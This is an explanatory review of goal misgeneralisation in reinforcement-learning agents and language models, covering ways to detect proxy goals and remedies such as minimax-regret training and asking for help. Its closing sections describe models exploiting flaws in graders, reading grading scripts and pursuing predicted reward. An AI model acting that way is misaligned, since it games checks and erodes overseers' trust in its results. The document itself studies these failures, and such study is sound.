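A game agent's policy can be a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained such trees with a method called SYMPOL. Decision trees are normally hard to train by gradual adjustment because their answers switch abruptly between yes and no, so most small adjustments have no effect. SYMPOL uses the yes-or-no questions when the agent acts, but treats them as smooth when it calculates how to adjust the tree. The finished trees averaged about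 50 nodes (questions and actions), few enough for a person to read.

Marton and colleagues' case study used DistShift, a small grid where an agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task consistently, but nothing in its decision tree directed it to the goal. The tree amounted to two rules. The agent kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and it did not step into lava.

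The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they had expected from the tree. They retrained it on levels with random positions. The new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and it solved the altered levels.

Marton and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck is closer to having a habit that no longer works than to skilfully pursuing another goal. Orseau and colleagues' model classified a similar wall-following system as a device. The environment's designers had built it to test for misgeneralisation, so the researchers had reason to expect a fault, but they found the fault by reading the tree, before running any separating tests.

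A more common way to get a readable policy is to train a neural network and then fit a decision tree to imitate it. The tree may behave differently from the network, so someone reading the tree may be studying the wrong policy. On a pendulum-control task where scores closer to zero are better, a network scored −191, but two trees fitted to imitate a network scored −1,251 and −854. SYMPOL instead trains the tree itself as the policy, and its tree scored −323.

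Readability can also reduce performance. On a simulated moon landing, the network scored 241 and the SYMPOL tree −57. Marton's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, which includes the SYMPOL work, lists images among the inputs that tree-based models handle poorly. This rules out using the method directly on agents that receive only pixels, such as those in CoinRun.

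### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make policies for image-based games readable by dividing them into stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed, using formulas people chose in advance. A small network learns to select actions from these relations, and the researchers then fit a decision tree to the network.

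When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree for Pong, they found that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. Blüml and colleagues later tested this weakness. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

A tree fitted to a network can be misleading, so Delfosse and colleagues tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary neural networks trained on the full images. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

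Nobody had planted this fault, and the researchers describe it as previously unknown, despite Pong's long use in reinforcement-learning research. They call it "goal misalignment", although the problem was probably the cue the agent used, not its goal. Reading the policy did reveal a wrong goal in another game, Kangaroo. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but the agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. Punching monkeys earned more reward than climbing, so the reward was at fault and the agent had not misgeneralised.

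The method can reveal only what its stages can represent. Delfosse and colleagues mostly used a nearly perfect object list taken directly from the game's memory. They also trained agents with noisy positions and with 5% of objects missing, and performance suffered noticeably in only one game. The more serious limitation is that the method included no concept for the layout of a maze, so it could not have expressed a preference for the top right corner as simply as it expressed the preference for the opponent's paddle.

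### Finding the cheese inside a network

Most learned policies are neural networks, which nobody can read as a list of rules. But researchers can look for internal signals that correspond to a goal, then alter them to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Mini and colleagues did this with their maze agent, a network of 3.5 million weights. About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose activity tracked the cheese's location.

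A signal can track the cheese's position without affecting what the agent does. To test for an effect, the researchers replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The replacement changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influenced the agent's choice mainly by carrying the cheese's position, although the 11% suggests they also carried some other information.

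The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they averaged the probabilities the agent gave to each step of the direct path to a chosen square. With no cheese in the maze, the average over all squares in small mazes was 0.647 when they altered one channel and 0.695 when they altered all 11. Moving real cheese to the square worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

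The researchers also recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this signal from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar signal for the top right corner attracted the agent when added but did not repel it when subtracted. If each goal had one internal setting that controlled its strength, both signals should have worked in both directions.

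These results help distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill. The network had information about where the cheese was that could affect its actions, so its trips to the corner were not simply a failure to detect cheese. The study is weaker evidence that inspection can discover unintended preferences. Mini and colleagues chose this agent because it was already known to misgeneralise, and the 11 channels tracked the intended goal, not the proxy.

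Later research has applied similar methods to other agents. The forum post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a smaller network that has to collect keys in a set order before reaching a gem. The post calls replication in other environments and network designs the most critical target for future work. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used internal representations of concepts to determine whether an agent was planning, and reports evidence of planning in both its main environment and a version of Pac-Man. Evidence of planning is relevant to the stricter sense of "goal", which requires a system to choose its behaviour by predicting outcomes.

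*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used behavioural tests and *probes* (small models that predict a fact from a network's internal activity) to study a language model agent navigating a grid. The probes recovered a rough map that included the agent's position and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. The paper argues that behavioural tests alone cannot establish how an agent represents and pursues its objectives.

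### Separating a network's signals

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that reconstructs another network's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to concepts people can understand. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a small agent that sorts shapes into four buckets.

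In each episode, one of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape. Circles, for example, belong in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent has no information about which rule applies until it makes a move, so even the best policy is wrong about half the time on its first move. The trained agent usually tried the same rule first and switched to the other if its move was rejected.

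Tan and colleagues selected a feature as an indicator of a concept if the concept was present at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. For the four shapes, at least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions that involved the shape, and for the four buckets, the figure was 100%. But the selected features for a bucket were wrongly active in different decisions, so when any of them was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time.

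One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This closely matches the agent's default guess. If the rules were equally common, reward gave the agent no reason to try either one first, so the default may be an accidental preference of the kind that can form between equally good actions. However, the default was also visible in the agent's behaviour, and the researchers, who knew both rules, had expected such a strategy. They did not alter the features to see whether the agent's choices changed, so their evidence that these features drive behaviour is weaker than Mini and colleagues' evidence for the cheese channels.

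Networks may also be hardest to interpret when they are most likely to have learned a proxy. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a CoinRun network, proposes that networks become easier to interpret as their training environments become more diverse. If so, a very uniform training environment would make an agent both more likely to acquire a proxy and harder to inspect for one.

### Saliency maps as a source of guesses

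A *saliency map* shows which parts of an image influenced a network's decision. One way to make one is to blur small patches of the image and measure how much each blur changes the network's output. The result looks like a map of the agent's attention, and researchers have often interpreted it that way.

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 46 claims about game agents that researchers had supported with saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind experimentally.

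In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A gap through the bricks lets the ball get behind the wall, and the map was bright around such a gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If it had, the map should have stayed bright around the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks and the gap sideways. Instead, the brightness around the gap depended heavily on the gap's position.

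In the maze game Amidar, researchers thought enemies were brighter on the map when they were close to the player, a pattern that made sense in the game. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not confirm this, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

The Amidar maps also highlighted the displayed score, which a good player has little reason to look at. Atrey and colleagues tried holding the score constant, counting it down, resetting it repeatedly and replacing it with random numbers. These changes affected the agent's performance to different degrees, often because the agent died early, but the maps hardly changed. The maps had therefore revealed a real and unexpected dependence on the score, but not what the agent used it for. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations.

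Delfosse and colleagues' work with Pong supports this conclusion. Saliency maps for the ordinary networks looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles, yet the agents could not play when the opponent was invisible. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues could not rule out from saliency maps that the coin mattered to the CoinRun critic. Comparing the critic's estimates with and without a coin was a more direct test.

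### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the tester must know beforehand | Access needed | What it can miss | Has it found something unplanned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating tests | The intended goal and possible proxies | The agent and a way to alter its situation | Unlisted proxies and rare choices | Yes: preferences based on colour channels, and reliance on incidental cues in Atari games |
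| Decision-tree policy | What each input means | A policy trained as a tree | Rules in trees too large to read | Not in DistShift, which was designed to expose the fault |
| Concept-based policy | Which objects and relations might matter | A policy built in readable stages and a way to identify objects | Anything outside the chosen concepts | Yes: the use of the opponent's paddle in Pong |
| Inspecting network signals | Which goal or concept to look for | The network's internal activity | Other signals for the same goal, and concepts nobody looked for | Not a new proxy in the maze or shape-sorting studies |
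| Saliency maps | Very little | The network's outputs, and for some maps its weights | How the agent uses a highlighted feature | Only as a lead: the displayed score in Amidar |

Most of the unplanned discoveries concern cues that an agent relied on, not outcomes it preferred. The clearest exception is the preference for particular colour channels, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek found with behavioural tests, but only after training hundreds of agents and considering how computers store images.

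Methods that reveal part of the policy are most useful for finding more proxies to test. In Pong, the tree suggested that the agent was following its opponent, and hiding the opponent confirmed it. The researchers would have had little reason to try this without the tree, but they needed the test to be sure that the tree described the network correctly and that ordinary agents had the same problem.

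The choice of detection method may depend more on a person's access to the system than on how accurate each method is. A manufacturer can run a thermostat's learning program on thousands of simulated households, some with guests and some without, and compare the resulting schedules. The owner can usually only read the schedule and notice when the house is too cold.

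## What reduces the risk during training and use?

The most direct remedy is to vary training levels. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made goal failures much rarer.

But a developer has to know to vary the coin's position, and could not have learned this from the original rewards. Moving the coin also leaves other regularities, such as its colour, unchanged. One can object to any remedy that it needs information the original feedback did not contain, so it is worth asking where that information comes from in each case.

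Accurate feedback does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent could learn to predict the correct label, or to predict the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they can behave differently in new situations.

### How many separating cases does training need?

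In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. A simulated mouse in a maze had to find cheese usually placed in the top left corner, find cheese usually placed on a dish, or open chests with keys. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the proxy until separating levels made up about one in ten levels in the corner and key mazes, and about one in 100 in the dish maze.

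The number of examples alone does not explain why the corner maze needed a larger share than CoinRun. Each corner-maze agent trained on roughly 1.5 million generated mazes, so a 1% share came to about 15,000 separating levels, which was not enough. In CoinRun, about 2,000 made a large difference.

The amount of reward the proxy loses matters more. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a share *α* of training levels are separating levels. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most *α* on average. If training can stop at any policy within *ε* of the best average reward, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, it can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. For example, this can happen when *α* = 0.01 and *ε* = 0.02. If 90% of the levels in use are separating levels, and the proxy loses more than 0.8 in each, the same policy will lose more than 0.72 on average. Abdel Sadek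 and colleagues prove that this outcome is possible, but their theorem does not model the learner's biases, so it gives no estimate of how likely the outcome is.

The risk also depends on how prominent the proxy is in the agent's input. The agent saw the dish maze as a stack of grids, six marking the dish and only one marking the cheese. When the researchers marked the dish on a single grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few separating levels. Each extra copy of the dish's position made the agent more likely to learn the proxy, although the rewards and the mazes were unchanged.

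Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of dish mazes were separating levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still achieved less than most of the regret-based methods described below did in 200 million.

Leaving the correction until late in training may also be risky. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that early preferences persisted through a second stage of training. But nothing in that stage penalised the old preferences, so the result gives little evidence about whether cases that separate the intended goal from the unintended one work when they come late.

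### Training on the levels with the largest regret

If separating levels are rare, a developer can try to make the agent practise them more often. One way to find them is to measure *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets:

*G*(*π*, *θ*) = max<sub>*π*′</sub> *V*(*π*′, *θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*)

Here *θ* is a level, *π* is the agent's policy, *V* is the average total reward a policy earns in that level, and *π*′ ranges over all possible policies. If the mouse could earn 0.9 by getting the cheese but sits in the corner and earns nothing, its regret is 0.9. If walls surround the cheese, no policy can earn anything, so the regret is 0.

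In *minimax-regret training*, a second program, the *adversary*, selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. The aim is to make the agent's largest regret in any level as small as possible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary select for low reward instead in the corner maze, usually about 80% of its levels were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels. The mice failed to learn even the ordinary task.

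The adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels and regularly examines new batches of 256. If one level in 1,000 is a separating level, one turns up about every four batches. A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret in ordinary levels but high regret in a separating level, so that level stays in the store and the mouse keeps training on it. Once the mouse has learned to get the cheese there, its regret falls and the adversary favours other levels. ACCEL, a more flexible adversary, also makes altered copies of stored levels by changing walls or moving the mouse's starting point, which can turn one separating level into many.

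The theoretical guarantee assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Training that comes within *ε* of this minimum produces a policy whose regret is at most *ε* in every level. Its average regret over any mixture of those levels is therefore also at most *ε*, however common separating levels become.

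The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes that the reward is still correct in them. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is up to *η* below the maximum, the bound rises to *ε* + *η*. The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't observe everything relevant. If two levels look identical but require opposite turns, every policy has some regret in at least one of them, and reducing regret in other levels below that unavoidable amount doesn't improve the training objective.

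The experiments compared adversaries that knew the best possible score with adversaries that had to estimate it.

| Maze | Separating levels that ordinary training needed | Results with regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares than ordinary training |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at lower shares with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

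With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested. Computing exact regret was feasible only because the mazes were small. For the keys and chests, the program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting them in each maze. Regret-based training also took longer, about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese mazes, because the adversary needed extra runs to assess its levels.

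The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current score from the highest score it has ever achieved in that level. An agent that has never found the cheese in a level therefore appears to have no regret there, and the adversary may discard a level the agent needs to train on. This was especially a problem with the keys and chests, because chests were scarce in the separating levels and the agent was unlikely to score well by luck.

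Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a similar weakness when they trained agents on mazes that occasionally required a key. They propose comparing what the agent achieves with the highest total reward its critic estimates along the way. This outperformed existing estimates, especially when combined with a program that builds each level as the agent explores it. They did not test for goal misgeneralisation, but the method could in principle detect a proxy, since a critic that predicts a reward at the wall will be wrong when the coin is elsewhere. However, to exclude impossible levels, they score any level the agent has never solved as zero, which would also exclude solvable levels where the agent always pursues the proxy.

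Regret is also an imperfect guide to harm, because an agent can fall short of the best outcome without doing harm, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues. Suppose there are two levels, and in each the outcome without an agent would be worth 0. In the first, the agent earns 4 out of a possible 10, so the regret is 6. In the second, it earns −3 when the best possible is 1, so the regret is 4. The adversary will concentrate on the first level because the regret is higher, although the agent is useful there and does damage in the second.

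The strength of the objection about outside information depends on the training levels. If they include even a few separating levels, the original feedback already favours the intended goal, and the adversary adds only an estimate of what the agent could have earned. If they include none, the adversary has no such levels to amplify. In that case, ACCEL succeeded only when the researchers let it move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, so the missing information came from people who knew what to vary.

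### A language model as reviewer

A language model may be able to suggest what to vary. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a maze agent for 50 million steps with the cheese in the top-right region. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo text examples of the agent's runs, told it that the agent was supposed to reach the cheese, and asked how the agent might fail in other settings.

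GPT-4 pointed out in 80% of queries that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location. But the answer reproduced in the paper lists eight possible problems, including moving walls, irregular mazes and decoy cheese. The researchers already knew which of these mattered, but a developer who did not would have had to investigate all eight.

Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that the true reward might not be available in the varied mazes, so they did not simply continue training there. They recorded 158 runs of the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever run came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it in place of the original reward for the last 25 million training steps, in the original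 mazes.

They tried ten sizes for the region that contained the cheese in training. At seven sizes, the corrected agent did better in new mazes than an agent trained only on the original reward. At the other three, it did about as well. It did no better when the cheese was always in the corner, because the corrected reward could never penalise going to the corner in the original mazes. The study appears to have trained only one agent of each kind per size, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

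GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and those needed three moves or fewer. A reviewer can therefore be useful without being able to do the task, and today's language models would presumably make fewer mistakes. The extra information came partly from the model's general knowledge of how training goes wrong and partly from the prompt, which stated the intended goal. Someone would still need to state that goal correctly, even with a better model.

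### Keeping more than one interpretation open

The learner can also keep several explanations of its rewards, as in the proprietary algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues tested on CoinRun. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right and saving images but receiving no rewards. The algorithm compared these images with what it had recorded in training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

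The paper does not explain in detail how the algorithm finds these alternatives. A related published method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs and penalises them for making similar predictions on new, unlabelled examples. All the outputs must still fit the labelled data, so they tend to use different features that predicted the training labels equally well.

A "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two reward functions collected the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The researchers also showed a person one typical image for each reward function and asked them to choose the right function. After 100,000 more training steps with the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. It also went back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind.

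Correcting the agent took only a single choice between two pictures, but the agent also needed images from levels that separated the coin from the wall to find where the two interpretations disagreed. Choosing between two interpretations takes one yes-or-no answer and choosing among eight takes at least three, but no number of answers will identify the right one if it isn't among the candidates. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong.

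The same idea could help a thermostat after a guest's visit. If someone chose 18°C on Friday and Saturday, the thermostat could keep two explanations, that the household likes cool weekends and that the change was temporary. Both predict the same settings until the next Friday, when the thermostat could prompt the owner to choose between them. Exception flagging, by contrast, requires the owner to recognise the exception when making the change.

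### Asking for help

An agent may also be able to ask for help in unfamiliar situations without first working out what its rewards might mean. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using a standard CoinRun agent in levels with misplaced coins. Whenever the agent asked for help, a second agent trained on such levels chose its next move.

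Five of the triggers measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action, such as how low the probability of its most likely action was. The agent asked for help when this measure passed a threshold based on its training runs. All five improved its results, even when it asked very rarely, and none was clearly better than the others.

But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues don't report the exact share of requests that came too late, but they argue that asking this late largely defeats the purpose, since a mistake may already have done harm.

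They then tried an anomaly detector, which learned what ordinary training images looked like and requested help when a new image differed enough from them. This worked better, particularly when it used the agent's internal representation of the image. Asking at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the uncertainty triggers. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the agent often got help before it passed the coin.

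To see how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two more systems directly on the altered levels, which a developer normally could not do. The one given the game image learned to ask in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the agent's internal representation, asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network probably did not represent the coin at all, so no trigger based on that network could detect that the coin was in the wrong place.

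This may not be true of every agent. Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent that had trained with cheese in a range of positions, and found that some of its channels tracked the cheese. Varied training may therefore give an agent the information it needs to recognise when the intended goal and an unintended one diverge, even if it doesn't fully correct the agent's goal.

Trinh and colleagues measured the cost of help as the share of steps in which the agent asked. At 10%, a run of 200 steps would interrupt the supervisor 20 times. A later study by some of the same researchers, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, included this cost in the score. Each step under the expert's control costs

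*c* × (the expert's average reward per step)

where *c* is between 0 and 1. An agent that always hands over control keeps about half the expert's reward when *c* is 0.5, and almost nothing when *c* is 1.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a frequency tuned in advance, again did surprisingly well. Most methods fell far short of a system trained with access to the expert and the test environment. These tests covered unfamiliar situations in general, so they are less direct evidence about unintended goals than the CoinRun experiment. The experts were also programs, which, unlike people, do not tire of being asked.

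A supervisor who knows the intended goal can give the agent information it lacks, but the agent must also detect when it needs help. An agent that confidently pursues a proxy may have no internal sign of an error until it does not receive the reward it predicted.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where the extra information comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training | A designer who knows what to vary, and a correct reward in the new cases | Misses regularities nobody thought of; rare cases may have too little effect |
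| Minimax-regret training | A way to generate separating levels, a correct reward in them, and an estimate of the best possible score | Poor estimates can hide the levels that matter |
| Language-model review | A stated goal and the model's knowledge of likely failures | Errors by the reviewer; no gain if the training cases never separate the goals |
| Several interpretations | Unlabelled examples from new situations and a person's choice | The intended goal may not be among the candidates |
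| Asking for help | A supervisor who knows the intended goal | Requests may come too late or too often |

These remedies all need outside information, but some need much more than others. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent first needed images of the new levels, but a person's choice between two images then replaced a reward signal for every new level. Minimax-regret training needs much more, including a simulator and a reliable reward, but it can offer a guarantee that covers every level the simulator can produce.

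If an agent keeps several interpretations of its goal open, conflict between them might also be a better trigger for asking for help than uncertainty about its next move. A CoinRun agent with separate reward functions for the coin and the wall could ask as soon as it encountered a coin on a ledge, because the two functions would reward different actions there. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Trinh and colleagues tested this trigger.

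## Do the same mechanisms operate in large language models?

A large language model first learns to predict text and is then trained further to shape how it answers. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes many answers to each task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model that judges style. The CoinRun agent also learned by reinforcement learning, but a language model starts with a great many habits learned from text and has to use a single policy in very different situations.

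### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one unintended preference from its first signs to its cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. This didn't look especially alarming, but mentions of creatures increased further with GPT-5.4.

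The first clue was that goblins appeared mostly in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The instructions partly explained this, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was amplifying the habit.

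OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The comparison didn't control for other differences between the answers. Those with the creature words may also have been more playful in other ways, so the words themselves may not have caused the higher scores.

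The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it could not directly explain why the model mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the instructions and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins had doubled from 10% to 20% with the instructions, it would have risen from 0.1% to nearly 0.2% without them. We would expect this if training had strengthened one general tendency to use creature words, and the instructions only affected how often it showed.

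Reusing a model's outputs as training data can then spread the habit further. The reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and the model starts to produce it more often. When developers use those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model also learns the tic by imitation. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A thermostat that counts an untouched setting as approval has a similar problem, because it treats its own past choices as evidence for repeating them.

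OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

The case began as reward misspecification, because the training reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins highly. It became unintended spread when goblins turned up in conversations where that reward did not apply. It is not a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was pursuing goblins as an outcome. A habit of style explains the evidence equally well. The detour test could be adapted by forbidding metaphors and seeing whether the model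 found another way to mention goblins.

### How a trait grows when it accompanies reward

A simple equation can approximate how much more common a trait becomes with each step of reinforcement learning:

gain in *p* = *c* × *p* × *A*

Here *p* is the share of answers that have the trait, *c* is a constant that sets the pace of learning, and *A* is the average *advantage* of those answers, meaning how far their reward exceeds the average for the task. A rare trait grows slowly because few answers contain it, and a trait that every answer has does not grow because its average advantage is zero.

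Suppose answers with the trait earn *D* more reward on average than answers without it. Advantages over all answers average zero, so *A* must equal (1 − *p*)*D*, and the gain is *c* *p*(1 − *p*)*D*. For small steps, this is the same as

change in ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *c* *D*

The left side is the change in the trait's *log-odds*, so each step multiplies the odds by the same factor. Biologists use equations of this form, called *replicator dynamics*, to describe how a successful type of organism spreads through a population.

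For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a creature, these answers earn 0.1 more reward than the others, and *c* is 1. The odds of mentioning a creature then grow by about 10.5% per step.

| Training steps | Share of answers with a creature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 6.9% |
| 30 | 16.9% |
| 40 | 35.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% |
| 60 | 80.3% |

The first ten steps add less than two percentage points, while the ten steps from 40 to 50 add more than 24. A developer who looked early would see a harmless quirk, although the reward favoured creatures equally throughout. If the reward stopped favouring creatures after step 30, *D* would fall to zero and the share would stay at about 17%. In this equation, the share falls only if answers with creatures earn less than the others.

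A trait can spread without causing the extra reward. Suppose instead that the grader rewards only playfulness and that half the answers are playful. Creatures appear in 5% of the playful answers and 1% of the plain ones, or 3% overall. Five out of six answers with creatures are playful, so they score better on average and become more common. Once training has eliminated the plain answers, 5% of answers contain creatures and the growth stops, because all the answers are equally playful. A trait that only accompanies the rewarded quality stops spreading at that point, whereas one that the grader rewards directly can spread to almost every answer. To find out which kind the goblins were, OpenAI would have had to compare the scores of equally playful answers with and without them.

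*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) provides theoretical support for equations of this kind. It studies why models trained on automatically checked answers narrow to a few strategies, and derives a stochastic version of replicator dynamics for how answers that use the same strategy compete. An answer's share grows if its measure of success exceeds a reference level for the strategy, and shrinks otherwise.

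The exact form depends on the training algorithm. In the earlier example of a learner choosing between two actions, the natural policy gradient follows the log-odds equation on average. The ordinary policy gradient has an extra factor of 2*p*(1 − *p*), so a trait that starts at 1% would initially spread about 50 times more slowly. The table is therefore only a guide to the shape of the growth and can't be used to predict the number of steps.

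A large language model trains on many kinds of task at once, and a trait may increase reward on some and reduce it on others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to replace qualitative arguments with quantities that researchers can compare and test. The team reports verifying the framework across different training pipelines and models.

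Such measurements could help with cases like the goblins, where the overall rise in a habit does not show which rewards caused it. If the Nerdy reward caused most of the rise, removing it should largely stop the growth. If other rewards also favoured creatures, the habit would keep growing until developers found and removed those too.

### What carries over from small agents

Correlated reward seems to work in much the same way in simple learning systems and large language models. Creature words accompanied high scores less reliably than the wall accompanied the coin in CoinRun, but the equation requires only a difference in average reward. The keys in the keys-and-chests game were also an imperfect proxy.

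Learned preferences also persist in large language models, though GPT-5.5's goblin habit is ambiguous evidence for this. Brown and Young's maze agents kept early preferences through a second stage of training that no longer rewarded those preferences. GPT-5.5's habit looks similar, but its fine-tuning data contained new examples of goblins, so we can't tell whether the habit would have persisted without them.

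Better evidence for both persistence and spread comes from an OpenAI experiment. Researchers mixed a small amount of training that rewarded beneficial traits into a broader, ordinary reinforcement-learning run. The model became more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction. It also did better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception, harmful advice and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a grader. It improved even on tasks and grading methods that the training had not used. When the researchers confined the training to one domain, seemingly unrelated behaviour still improved. The traits also persisted when people tried to steer the model towards harm.

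This is the same general kind of spread as with the goblins, but in a direction the developers wanted. It suggests that training a language model on a narrow set of situations often changes its broad tendencies. A good reward is therefore more useful to a developer, and a slightly wrong one more harmful, because the effects of either are likely to extend beyond the setting where it was applied.

### When the grader becomes the proxy

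The CoinRun agent received images of a game and had no information about the program that awarded its points. A language model's training text may describe how companies train and grade language models, and in a coding task the model can sometimes open the grading script. The model can therefore represent the grading process and pursue whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. "Belief" here means information that affects what the model does, and implies no awareness. A model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking, as the CoinRun agent earned its points by running right.

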